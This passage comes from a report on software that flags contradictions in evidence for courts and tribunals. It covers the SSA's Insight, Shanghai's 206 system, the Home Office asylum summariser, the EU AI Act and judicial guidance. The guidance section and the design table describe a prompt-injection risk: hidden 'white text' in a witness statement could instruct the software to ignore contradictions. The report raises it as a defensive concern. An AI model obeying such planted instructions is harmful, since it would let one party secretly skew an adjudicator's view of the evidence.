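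The evidence from the hearing offices is weaker. The SSA introduced Insight at five sites in September 2017 and reached the rest by September 2018, hoping better drafts would lead to fewer remands. Decision writers had to use it for decisions fully in the claimant's favour. The agency counted how often staff ran the program but did not compare decisions written with and without it or track its effect on remands, so the auditors could not tell whether remands had fallen. The SSA told them it could not guarantee a reduction, because many factors determine whether the council sends a case back.

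The SSA could have used the gradual rollout to separate the software's effect from most other changes, by choosing the first offices at random and comparing their remand rates with those of offices still waiting. By the time of the audit, the agency had spent more than $3.4 million on Insight.

The auditors also surveyed 633 employees with access to the program. Of the 302 who replied, 274 had used it.

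| Answer | Appeals staff (204 users) | Hearing staff (70 users) |
|---|---|---|
| The flags were accurate | 80% | 80% |
| The flags were useful | 76% | 69% |
| Insight made their work faster | 37% | 10% |
| Insight made their work slower | 7% | 23% |

The difference in speed makes sense. A flag saves appeal analysts from searching for errors in someone else's decision, but it gives decision writers more work. One user said most of the feedback arrived after the draft was finished, when a correction meant rewriting part of it. Some lost time with a drafting tool may be a sign that people are acting on the flags.

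In 49 survey comments, respondents said the flags were not material. Insight therefore has the same problem as software that compares witness statements, even though the 30 issues it flags are fixed in advance. The SSA office responsible for disability policy had not reviewed the flags, and a rule based on a misreading of policy would repeat the mistake in every case. The agency accepted the auditors' recommendation to have that office review the flags.

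Glaze and colleagues reported in 2022 that Insight was in full use at both levels. They wrote that the SSA's internal studies linked it to better work, but that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy and remands were still limited.

Insight could also make a bad decision look better. A writer who receives an inconsistency flag can reconsider the finding or just delete one of the conflicting sentences. Deleting the sentence leaves the claimant with the same result and removes a sign of error that an appeal body might have noticed. The agency could check for this by sampling drafts from before and after a flag and recording whether the reasoning changed or only the wording.

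### Predictions withheld from adjudicators

The SSA's appeals office also built a model that estimated a claimant's probability of winning benefits. According to Glaze and colleagues, the agency did not share these probabilities with adjudicators, to avoid prejudicing the outcomes. Staff used them to move likely winners forward in the queue.

The model predicted success too often. It flagged about 10% of cases as likely to succeed, when the usual rate of fully favourable decisions was 2.5–3%. If that rate applied to the cases it assessed, at most three in ten of those it flagged could have received one. That is acceptable for ordering a queue, where a wrong prediction mainly makes someone else wait longer. But an adjudicator who saw the same prediction might start from it when deciding the case.

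This is a useful precedent for separating information that helps manage a caseload from information that bears on the decision. The same separation would be harder with contradiction flags, because an adjudicator can judge a case without knowing the claimant's chance of winning but does need to know that two important passages conflict.

### Shanghai's 206 system

The 206 system checks criminal evidence for gaps and contradictions, including those between a suspect's successive statements. In a theft case, it might flag a missing valuation of the stolen goods or a change in the suspect's account of where he spent the evening. It is much closer than Insight to the software that would produce the warehouse flags, because it checks the evidence itself.

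Wu and Lin, in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, describe how prosecutors also use the system to guide their decisions. They enter the details of a case and receive similar past cases, a suggestion on whether to detain the suspect and a predicted sentence. A model trained on earlier verdicts uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven him. Judges use the system too, and the authorities expect it to be used in every criminal case in Shanghai.

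Wu and Lin, who had access to data from Shanghai's prosecution service, report that cases handled with the system took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with its support, compared with 65.6% of those made without it. Wu and Lin also think that the system reduces arbitrary detention and makes sentences more consistent.

These figures do not measure how well the evidence check works. A 23% time saving could come entirely from faster searches for similar cases, even if most of the contradiction flags were wrong. To assess the flags, someone would have to measure their recall and precision on a sample of real case files.

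The acceptance rate is also hard to interpret. The system learns from past verdicts, so its recommendations should resemble what judges usually decide, but a typical sentence can still be wrong for a particular defendant. A judge who consults the system may also see the same suggestion as the prosecutor, so agreement between them could mean that both followed the software.

In Wu and Lin's fieldwork, prosecutors found it very hard to depart from the system's recommendation once they had seen it, even when the facts might have justified a different sentence. Experiments with judges have also found this anchoring effect. It is a particular risk when a system shows evidence flags and a predicted sentence together, because a prosecutor who has already seen "three to five years" may treat filling a gap in the evidence as a formality before the expected conviction.

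Responsibility also becomes unclear. If a sentence is wrong, the prosecutor can blame the system, and the company that built it can blame the person who relied on it. Similarly, a judge who convicted someone on contradictory testimony could point out that the software for checking evidence had flagged nothing.

The most serious concern is that defence lawyers cannot use the system or challenge its algorithms, and often do not know that it was used in the case. Its evidence flags could help them. A missing forensic report weakens the prosecution's case, and a confession that contradicts the suspect's earlier denials may suggest that someone pressured him. If only the prosecution sees these flags, it can fill the gaps before trial without the defence knowing about them.

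The check on successive statements worsens this imbalance, because even an honest suspect whom the police question repeatedly will tend to get more flags than a witness they question once. He can explain a change in his account only if someone tells him about it.

Many of these cases never reach a contested trial. Wu and Lin report that 87% of criminal cases in China now go through a procedure in which suspects admit guilt in return for leniency, and that prosecutors may show them the predicted sentence during negotiations. A suspect who thinks the computer has already decided his sentence may accept an offer without learning of a gap in the evidence against him.

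The system can still protect suspects. A prosecutor who receives a gap flag early may drop a weak case or send the police to look for the missing evidence, and either is better than discovering the problem after months of detention. Wu and Lin believe many of the risks come from how officials use the technology. They suggest giving the defence access to the system and having judges form an initial view before consulting it. There is little direct experimental evidence that forming a view first works. Defence access does not depend on a psychological effect, because a lawyer who can see a flag can answer it.

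### The Home Office's interview summaries

In Britain, the Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to summarise asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide the claims. A transcript can run to 50 pages or more. A companion tool searches the department's policy documents about applicants' home countries.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots of the summariser in 2024. Sixty officials used it in the first and 45 in the second, with a comparison group of 15 each time. Across both pilots, officials logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. Those with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. The officials recorded these times themselves.

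Technical specialists checked each summary before any official saw it. They removed 9% because of inaccuracies or missing information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The department compared a sample of decisions from the two groups and found similar quality in both. The comparison did not test what happens when an official relies on a bad summary, because the specialists had already removed the bad ones they found.

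The quality measure was not very reliable either. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) covers the work of the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the Home Office. It reports that senior caseworkers checked technical specialists' quality assessments of decisions and found only 38% satisfactory in the year to October 2025. The share was even lower the previous year, which included the pilots. Such inconsistent marking could easily have hidden a moderate effect on the quality of decisions.

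None of the 11 officials the department interviewed after the pilot felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and people are often unaware of such influence. In a survey after the first pilot, 77% of the 26 respondents said that the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23%, or about six people, were not fully confident in it.

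The summaries also did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left out references to keep the pilot technically simple, and some officials said the lack of references was why they saved little time. An official who doubted a sentence would have had to search up to 50 pages to check it. References would also have brought officials back to the transcript, where a detail missing from the summary might be a few lines from the cited passage, though the references themselves would not have revealed the omission.

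### How an omission becomes a contradiction

Suppose an applicant says in her interview that she went to the police station to report a threat and that an officer told her to go home. The summary mentions the threat but not the visit. Her lawyer later describes the visit in a statement. An official who compares that statement with the summary may conclude that she added the visit to strengthen her claim, although she described it in her interview.

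Flagging software would make the same mistake if it compared the statement with the summary instead of the transcript. It would quote both documents accurately and still be wrong about what she had said. A summary can also leave out a real conflict. If she gave two dates for the threat and the summary included only one, the official would not know to ask her about the other.

The applicant is the person most likely to notice such errors, but she never sees the summary. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) points out that she can correct the record of her interview, but not the text the software writes from it.

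Summaries can only include what the interview covered, and many interviews cover too little. Tuckett's inspectors found case files in which officials had asked applicants to limit their answers or had not properly explored important facts. Interviews were supposed to last about two hours, which more than 80% of the officials surveyed thought was too short. Even a perfect summary of such an interview would leave gaps in the applicant's account, and the official reading it might not realise that the interviewer had caused them.

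### Errors after the rollout

The summariser began operating on 27 April 2026, according to a written answer to Parliament by Alex Norris, then the minister for border security and asylum. The best figures on its performance since then come from *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation. The investigation identifies the underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is well behind current models.

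Home Office specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed the first assessment. The specialists examined 56 summaries a second time, and 30 of them failed again. Counting only those 30, the failure rate is about 15% of the sample. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the 95% range for the true rate is

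$$0.148 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.148 \times 0.852}{203}} \approx 10\% \text{ to } 20\%$$

Even the low end of this range is slightly above the 9% from the pilot. The comparison is loose, because the specialists may have applied different standards in the two periods, and Open Rights Group found the test for a failure unclear. But the summaries have evidently not become much more reliable since the pilot, and officials now receive them without a specialist checking each one first. The group estimates that the sample represents about 0.3% of the cases handled in those months. Illingworth notes that the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced.

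The failure rate may also understate omissions. Illingworth quotes a Home Office reply to a freedom of information request, which says a summary fails if specialists consider it unhelpful for getting to know the case or give it a low score for consistency. They also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. A specialist might still call a summary with a serious omission unhelpful, but it would be safer to fail any summary that omits a key fact, especially since omissions were harder for software to detect than false additions in the clinical tests.

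Officials can report bad summaries to a special inbox, which received seven reports in four months. That number is a poor measure of how many summaries were bad, because an official who relies on a summary is unlikely to discover what it left out.

### The dispute over the summaries

In the same parliamentary answer, Norris said that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence before deciding one. Regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document. In October 2026 a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that the tools "do not make decisions on claims" and that the department would publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

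If every official reads the full transcript, an omission from the summary should do little harm. Illingworth doubts that they do, because the 23 minutes saved came from reviewing transcripts, which suggests that the summary replaced some of that reading. But the Home Office designed the tool partly to help officials refamiliarise themselves with a case, so the saving could come from rereading less after one full reading. The pilot did not measure how much of each transcript officials read. The Home Office could find out by recording which pages they open and for how long.

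Working conditions make the requirement harder to rely on. In a survey that Tuckett cites, nearly 84% of officials thought senior managers put quantity ahead of quality. Inspectors calculated that only 54% of decisions reached the two highest quality scores in the year to October 2025, against a target of 75%. These figures also show that the old process was a poor baseline. A good summary could help an overworked official who would otherwise skim 50 pages, as long as it directed the official back to the relevant pages.

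*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) objects that officials do not have to check the summary against the transcript. It argues that leaving the final decision to a human does not solve the problem when the software has chosen what that person reads first. A duty to read all the evidence is not quite a duty to check the summary, since someone can read both documents and remember the clearer one.

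Open Rights Group also objects to the secrecy. The Home Office has not published the instructions it gives the model, and it does not tell applicants that software summarised their interviews. Neither tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms, although Illingworth notes that the courts service and the prosecution service have registered their own summarising tools. The Home Office says it is completing its entries retrospectively.

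In March 2026, Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion it had commissioned from three barristers. The opinion stresses that the tools write new text instead of indexing the original, so they may leave out facts that the official has a legal duty to consider. *Home Office use of AI in asylum decisions may be unlawful*, a notice from Cloisters, the chambers of two of the barristers, says the three concluded that aspects of the current use are likely to be unlawful, including the failure to tell applicants about it. The opinion also identifies possible breaches of data protection law if applicants cannot correct inaccurate summaries. It is legal advice to a campaigning organisation, so it does not bind a court or the Home Office.

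The group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit, and argues that the tools have not delivered the promised efficiency. According to Electronic Immigration Network, the group found that the monthly number of initial asylum decisions had fallen by about 42% since April 2026 compared with the same period in 2025, while the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. These figures show that saving 23 minutes on one task need not make the whole process faster, but they do not show that the summariser failed, because staffing, the mix of cases and the size of the backlog also affect them.

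### Checking the decision or checking the parties

The three tools work on different material, and their mistakes fall on different people.

| Tool | What it reads | What it produces | Who bears the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | The judge's draft or issued decision, with case data | Flags for about 30 quality issues | Staff who check a false flag, and any claimant whose decision contains an error it missed |
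| 206 system | The evidence in a criminal case, with past verdicts | Evidence flags, similar cases and a predicted sentence | Mostly the suspect, whose lawyer cannot see the output |
| Home Office summariser | The transcript of an asylum interview | A new, shorter text | The applicant, who does not see the summary |

Insight has the best results of the three tools, but they are poor evidence that software can safely check testimony. A contradiction in a judge's reasons is a defect whatever caused it, and the judge can correct it because she knows what she meant. But witnesses may contradict themselves for innocent reasons that only they can explain. A false flag about testimony can make an honest person look like a liar, which is worse than the few minutes a false Insight flag wastes.

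Checking only the decision cannot reveal evidence that the judge overlooked, such as the gate log. Software could instead compare the decision with the case file. In the warehouse case, it might flag that the draft finds a departure at 13:30 without mentioning the gate log, which shows the supervisor's card leaving at 14:40. The flag concerns the judge's reasoning, and she remains free to explain why the log does not change her mind. The software would also flag many documents that she had good reason to ignore, because a judge need not discuss every page. The flags would come late, because the hearing is usually over by the time a draft exists.

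## Rules and rulings on AI in courts and tribunals

Under most rules on AI in courts, a human must decide the case. The rules are less clear about software that only points to parts of the evidence. The European Union has detailed binding rules in its AI Act and its data protection law, and under both, much depends on how far the software influences the decision. Judges in England, Australia and China work mainly from guidance, which is often too general to settle whether they may use software that flags contradictions.

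### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) allows high-risk AI systems but requires their suppliers to meet standards on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. Three entries cover work that contradiction and gap flags could assist:

- Courts, in point 8(a): helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts. The entry also covers arbitration and other dispute resolution outside court if the outcome has legal effects.
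- Asylum, in point 7(c): helping public authorities to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including the reliability of the evidence.
- Criminal evidence, in point 6(c): helping law enforcement authorities to evaluate the reliability of evidence while they investigate or prosecute crimes.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), software's intended purpose determines whether an entry in the high-risk list covers it. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the rules simply by requiring a person to approve each output. The courts entry covers software intended for judges and can cover software for court-appointed experts, but it does not cover software for the parties or their lawyers. A contradiction checker sold to lawyers, like Wexler's, would fall outside the entry, but the same program might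 be high-risk if sold to judges.

Article 6(3) exempts software that would otherwise be high-risk if it carries out a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or performs a preparatory task for an assessment. The supplier decides for itself whether an exemption applies. Software cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their reliability or behaviour. A tool that ranked witnesses by how often they contradicted themselves could therefore lose the exemption, even if every flag was correct.

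### Whether a contradiction flag is preparatory

Recital 53 of the Act lists indexing, searching and linking as examples of preparatory tasks. A flag links two passages before the adjudicator assesses them, without recommending anything. The Commission's draft also exempts software that flags mismatched dates in a probation officer's risk form, because the software does not evaluate the offender. On this view, a notice that the worker and her doctor gave different dates is also preparatory.

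The argument against treating these flags as preparatory is that a preparatory task should have very little effect on the assessment that follows, and a flag about a central contradiction can change the result of a case. Adjudicators would have little reason to use the software if it couldn't. The Commission also wants suppliers to interpret the exemptions narrowly. In asylum cases, it considers that software materially influences the decision if it uses the applicant's statements to highlight inconsistencies or to flag or challenge evidence.

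The draft contains examples that support each side:

| Software | User | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a timeline from the evidence, without evaluating it | Court | Outside the courts entry |
| Compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions it does not address | Court | Exempt |
| Highlights word-for-word differences between an applicant's statements | Asylum authority | Exempt |
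| Identifies substantive or credibility-relevant discrepancies with earlier submissions | Asylum authority | High-risk |
| Analyses the consistency of statements to help assess a witness's credibility | Police | High-risk |

The exempt asylum tool would be a poor contradiction checker. It would highlight every harmless change of wording, and it could not find the timeline conflict in the warehouse case because that requires interpreting what the passages mean. A tool that interprets passages in this way for asylum officials is probably high-risk under the draft, even if its output never mentions credibility.

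The position in court is less clear because the draft has no example of software that flags contradictions in the evidence before a judge decides. A timeline that only listed 13:30 and 14:40 as the supervisor's departure times would fall outside the courts entry. Adding the words "these entries conflict" might bring it inside, since the European Commission treats police checks on whether evidence is consistent as evaluations of its reliability. A supplier would be wise to assume that a tool that flags contradictions is high-risk.

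The draft is more lenient towards summaries than flags. Software that produces neutral summaries of asylum interviews can qualify as preparatory. It loses the exemption if it adds facts, assesses credibility or links the applicant's statements to the law, but the Commission's examples do not include leaving facts out. Omissions from a summary can make an honest applicant look like a liar, and they are much harder to spot than an error in a flag that quotes both passages. Treating flags more strictly makes sense only if officials are likely to take them as evidence of lying. That risk is real, but it depends partly on how the flags are worded.

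The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI date from May 2026 and are not binding. Their general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that only the EU Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the EU AI Act. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports in its guide *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

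### Human oversight and the postponed deadline

If a flagging tool is high-risk, Article 14 requires the supplier to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

These requirements deal better with wrong flags than with missing ones, because a missing flag gives the adjudicator nothing to override. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, since there is limited evidence that warnings about it work. To understand the tool's limits, an adjudicator would need to know at least what share of the real problems in similar files it catches (recall) and what share of its flags are correct (precision).

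Articles 6 and 14 do not yet apply to these systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. Its recitals cite delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

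### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions, all with safeguards, are decisions that a contract requires, legislation authorises or the person has explicitly consented to.

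In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice narrowed the exemption that the word "solely" seems to give any system with a human decision-maker. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving such a score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the agency disclosed only the general method. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

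The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise, the applicant could not effectively obtain an explanation, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

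The reasoning in *SCHUFA* could also apply to a credibility score for asylum seekers. Suppose software rated each account from 0 to 100 and officials refused nearly everyone below 40. The score could then count as the decision, even though an official signed every refusal. A flag that marks two passages as contradictory is less like the score in *SCHUFA*, because it contains no prediction or proposed result and the official can read both passages. But if officials refused almost every applicant whose file contained a flag, a lawyer could argue that the software had effectively decided those cases.

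The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The Wisconsin judge who received bail recommendations went against them in roughly 30% of cases, which is well short of following them almost always. Even a very high rate of agreement would not prove reliance, since the software might be right. An authority could get better evidence by withholding the output in a random sample of cases and comparing decisions made with and without it.

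Article 22 does not cover the use of personal data by police and prosecutors in criminal cases, which falls under a separate EU directive. In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with provisions based on whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". British courts may consider *SCHUFA* but do not have to follow it.

### A missing correspondence file in Evans v HMRC

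In August 2025, a British tax judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed that he had used AI to help produce the First-tier Tribunal's decision in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). The case also shows how an adjudicator can deal with missing documents without assuming why they are missing.

Eleven appeals concerned capital gains tax on offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. The trusts were resident in the United Kingdom for part of the year and in New Zealand or Mauritius for the rest, and the taxpayers claimed relief under tax treaties. The tribunal first had to decide whether they had made valid claims in time and, if not, whether HMRC, the British tax authority, was barred from denying that they had.

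The taxpayers asked the judge to order HMRC to disclose five categories of documents, including tax returns and correspondence. HMRC replied that it had reviewed nine boxes, disclosed 417 documents and made all reasonable efforts to find the returns and related forms. It called the requests for correspondence too broad.

The judge had reasons to doubt the search. The taxpayers held eight documents from 2002 that were not on HMRC's list. They also relied on letters from 2009 and 2011 between HMRC and their former representative. On their face, the letters conflicted with HMRC's reported position that it had never told any of the taxpayers their claims were valid. HMRC's statement of case, which the judge had not seen, apparently did not mention the letters, and he found this striking if true.

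He listed five possible reasons for the omission. His order covered correspondence from 6 April 2000 to 31 January 2009, so it did not reach the letters from 2011. For the documents it did cover, it addressed each of the five possibilities:

| Possible reason | Relevant part of the order |
|---|---|
| HMRC had the letters but thought them irrelevant. | It had to disclose correspondence that the judge defined by date, subject and sender or recipient. |
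| HMRC had them but did not want to rely on them. | It had to disclose documents whether or not it relied on them or they supported its case. |
| HMRC had them but had not realised, because its search was inadequate. | It had to search again. |
| HMRC had found them but analysed them badly. | It had to produce a new list that clearly identified any documents not previously disclosed. |
| HMRC no longer had them. | It had to state when it last had any lost documents and what had happened to them. |

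He considered the last explanation "inherently implausible" and found the disclosure exercise inadequate. But he did not find that HMRC had hidden anything, or infer that the missing letters would have damaged its case. He also refused to accept a general explanation about papers moving between offices, because a statement in a legal submission is not evidence.

The judge excluded HMRC's internal papers and its communications with foreign tax authorities from the order. The taxpayers had requested them because they hoped to learn what HMRC had believed about their claims, but he thought that was speculative and saw little connection with the facts he had to decide. Software with a broad list of expected evidence could have flagged those papers as missing too, but whether they mattered depended on the legal issues.

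Software could probably have found the eight documents missing from HMRC's list by comparing the two sides' papers, but the taxpayers had already pointed them out.

### How the judge used AI

Judge McNall used Copilot Chat, a Microsoft tool that the judiciary provides on a private platform, mainly to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use AI for legal research, and he wrote that weighing the arguments and framing the order were entirely his own work.

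The judge in *Evans* thought the case was well suited to AI because it was a separate procedural question that he could decide from written submissions. He had heard no evidence, and nobody had asked him to decide whether anyone was honest or credible. He did not rule out using AI in cases about credibility, but his decision gives little support to a judge who wants to use it to summarise conflicting witness statements. Decisions of the First-tier Tribunal also do not bind other tribunals.

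The First-tier Tribunal applied a principle from *Medpro*, an earlier tax case, under which a fair reading of the decision must show that the judge exercised independent judgment. This test can detect when a judge has copied one side's arguments. It is less good at detecting what a summary left out, because a judge can reason independently from an incomplete account of the facts.

The barrister McGurk (2025), in *Use of AI in the Tribunal*, expects litigants to argue that they are entitled to see such summaries and learn how the judge checked them. The decision in *Evans* does not reproduce the summaries, so if they had omitted the taxpayers' best point, the taxpayers could have suspected it only from a gap in the judge's reasons. Disclosure would let them check the summaries for omissions, but it would also invite arguments about working notes that had no effect on the result.

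### Guidance for judges

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) replaced the April 2025 version that Judge McNall cited. It advises judges in England and Wales but does not have the force of legislation. Hogan Lovells' *Judicial AI guidance updated* highlights judges' personal responsibility for material produced in their name and a new warning about "white text". White text is the same colour as the page, so software can read it but people cannot see it. A party could use it in a witness statement to instruct the software to ignore any contradictions.

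Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, a law firm's note on the judicial guidance, reports that AI may help to summarise large bodies of text, but that judges should not use it for legal research or analysis. Comparing two witness statements does not clearly fall into either category. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's newer *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* covers safeguards and governance. Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* reports that, under the statement, AI can support court work but not replace judicial decision-making. That principle is compatible with contradiction flags but does not specify how much they may influence a judge.

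In November 2024, the Supreme Court of New South Wales told its judges in guidelines not to use generative AI to assess or analyse evidence before giving reasons for judgment. That could rule out a language model that looks for contradictions. It might still allow ordinary code to check a timeline of times entered by a clerk, even though both methods could produce the same flag.

UNESCO's 2025 *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* advise courts worldwide to follow principles such as transparency, accuracy and human oversight. A court could use them to ask whether a supplier has tested its system's flags and whether the parties can challenge those flags, but it would have to set the acceptable error rates itself.

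China's Supreme People's Court issued its opinions on judicial AI in 2022. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* describes them as the principal guidance on the subject as of August 2025, when China had no dedicated legislation on AI in court proceedings. Under the opinions, AI assists judges and does not replace their discretion. Some software in use looks for gaps or contradictions, including Shanghai's 206 system and one that prosecutors in Anhui province launched in April 2025.

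Judges who are formally free to disagree with software can still face considerable pressure to agree with it. In Jiangsu province, a court platform predicts the sentence and issues a warning if the judge's sentence differs from the prediction by more than a fixed threshold. The judge may be free to ignore the warning, but can avoid it by agreeing with the prediction. A contradiction flag, by contrast, does not give the judge a preferred answer to depart from.

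### AI in the evidence itself

Witnesses and experts also use AI, which makes contradictions harder to interpret. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's consultation paper *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria's Courts and Tribunals* warns that generative AI may distort the meaning or tone of a witness statement. It cites *DPP v Khan*, an Australian sentencing case in which Justice Mossop gave little weight to a character reference from the offender's brother because it appeared to be AI-generated.

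In October 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, recommended that witnesses and experts be required to declare any use of AI in preparing statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). The recommendation does not bind the courts, but such a rule would help an adjudicator interpret flagged contradictions. If the warehouse supervisor had dictated "about half past one, I think" and a drafting tool had changed it to "13:30", his statement would appear to contradict the gate log more clearly than his own words did. A declaration would give the adjudicator a reason to ask him what he originally said.

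## Design limits that keep credibility with the adjudicator

Even an accurate flag can push an adjudicator towards disbelieving someone, for instance if its wording assigns blame or it arrives too late for the witness to answer. The limits below cover what the software shows and how a court or tribunal uses it. Nobody seems to have tested any of them with adjudicators deciding whom to believe, so the evidence in the last column comes mostly from other tasks.

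| Limit | Failure it should prevent | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Quote both passages, with page references | The adjudicator relies on a misquotation or loose paraphrase. | Favourable experiments with people |
| End with a neutral question | The wording blames someone for the conflict. | Mixed experiments with people |
| Give no credibility score, ranking of witnesses, tally per party, proposed finding or inference from a gap | The software in effect decides whom to believe. | Mostly favourable experiments on recommendations, none on tallies or gaps |
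| Check separately from drafting | A draft adopts one version of events and hides the other. | Favourable experiments on software |
| Use a published expected-evidence list | The software misses gaps or invents them. | Favourable experiments on lists, none on publishing them |
| Examine both sides' evidence alike | Only one party attracts suspicion. | Proposal only |
| Treat hidden instructions as text | A party secretly controls the flags. | Real attempts, no measured defence |
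| Let the adjudicator read the file first | The flags shape the first impression. | Little direct evidence |
| Show the parties the flags | A witness loses without a chance to explain. | Legal principle, no experiment with flags |
| State what the software searched | An empty list reassures too much. | Proposal only |
| Require reasons that rest on evidence | The flag itself becomes the reason for disbelief. | One discouraging related experiment |
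| Keep a log | An appeal court cannot tell what the adjudicator saw. | Proposal only |

### A warehouse flag in two forms

Here is a bad flag for the conflict over the date of the worker's fall:

> High-severity contradiction (confidence 92%). The worker changed the date of her accident. She told her doctor it happened on 2 March and now claims it was 3 March. This is her second inconsistency. Treat her account with caution.

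An acceptable version, with invented page numbers and wording, would be:

> Date of the fall.
> Worker's witness statement (A), page 2: "At ten past two on 3 March I slipped near the loading bay."
> Medical report of 6 March (D), page 1: "History: fall on 2 March."
> Do these passages describe the same fall? If so, when did it happen?

The adjudicator can check the second version in seconds. The first has no quotations, and almost every phrase in it goes beyond noticing a mismatch:

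| Words in the bad flag | Problem |
|---|---|
| "High-severity" | This is a view on materiality. The date may hardly matter if the employer accepts that she fell at work. |
| "Confidence 92%" | The figure may describe how sure the software is that the passages conflict, but a reader could take it as the chance that she is lying. |
| "Changed the date" | She may have given the same date every time, and the doctor may have mistyped it. |
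| "Told her doctor" | The report does not state where the date came from. |
| "Now claims" | "Claims" sounds doubtful, and "now" suggests a new story. |
| "Second inconsistency" | A tally counts against people who have given more statements. |
| "Treat her account with caution" | This is a proposed credibility finding. |

A question can also contain an accusation. "Why did you give your doctor a different date?" assumes that the witness did. She should be able to answer without first accepting anyone's explanation of the conflict.

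For the missing affidavit, the flag could read:

> The employer's response (E), paragraph 6, cites an affidavit from the first-aider. The software did not find it in the five documents supplied. Does the affidavit exist, and can the employer provide it?

A flag that reads "The employer withheld the affidavit" would be unacceptable because it implies a motive. "The employer has not proved its account" would be worse because it is an inference that depends on the law and on the employer's explanation.

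### Evidence for the limits on output

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to accept an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the documents behind the verdict and found them more useful than anything else on the screen, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when the AI also wrote an explanation. A flag should therefore contain quotations from the evidence without interpretation.

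The flag itself needs to include the quotations. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people clicked on an AI's sources only 22–28% of the time. But two short quotations can mislead if the next line of the statement resolves the conflict, so the flag should also show a few lines on either side of each quotation, which makes the list longer.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues in which sources helped people reject wrong answers, while explanations made them rely on the AI more. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. An asylum official who has read two conflicting quotations might similarly feel that she understands the problem and not ask the applicant about it. The flag ends with a question meant to prevent this.

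Research on AI-generated questions gives only moderate support for that idea. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* compared AI questions with ordinary AI explanations in a study where 210 people judged whether statements were logically valid. According to *Is That Clear?*, questions designed to make people reason about an AI's answer can help them notice flawed claims. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) offers a system for writing such questions, mainly for doctors.

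But Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, found no reliable gain in accuracy when an AI asked people to reflect on its advice about meals for diabetics. They suspect the extra effort may even have lowered performance. Only 18 of the 108 participants received the questions, so this is weak evidence. The question in a flag also has a different purpose, because someone with first-hand knowledge can answer it.

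The case against recommendations is stronger. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Others explored the evidence without a recommendation, and a control group worked alone. Accuracy was similar in all the groups, so the researchers also measured how much evidence people wanted before answering yes:

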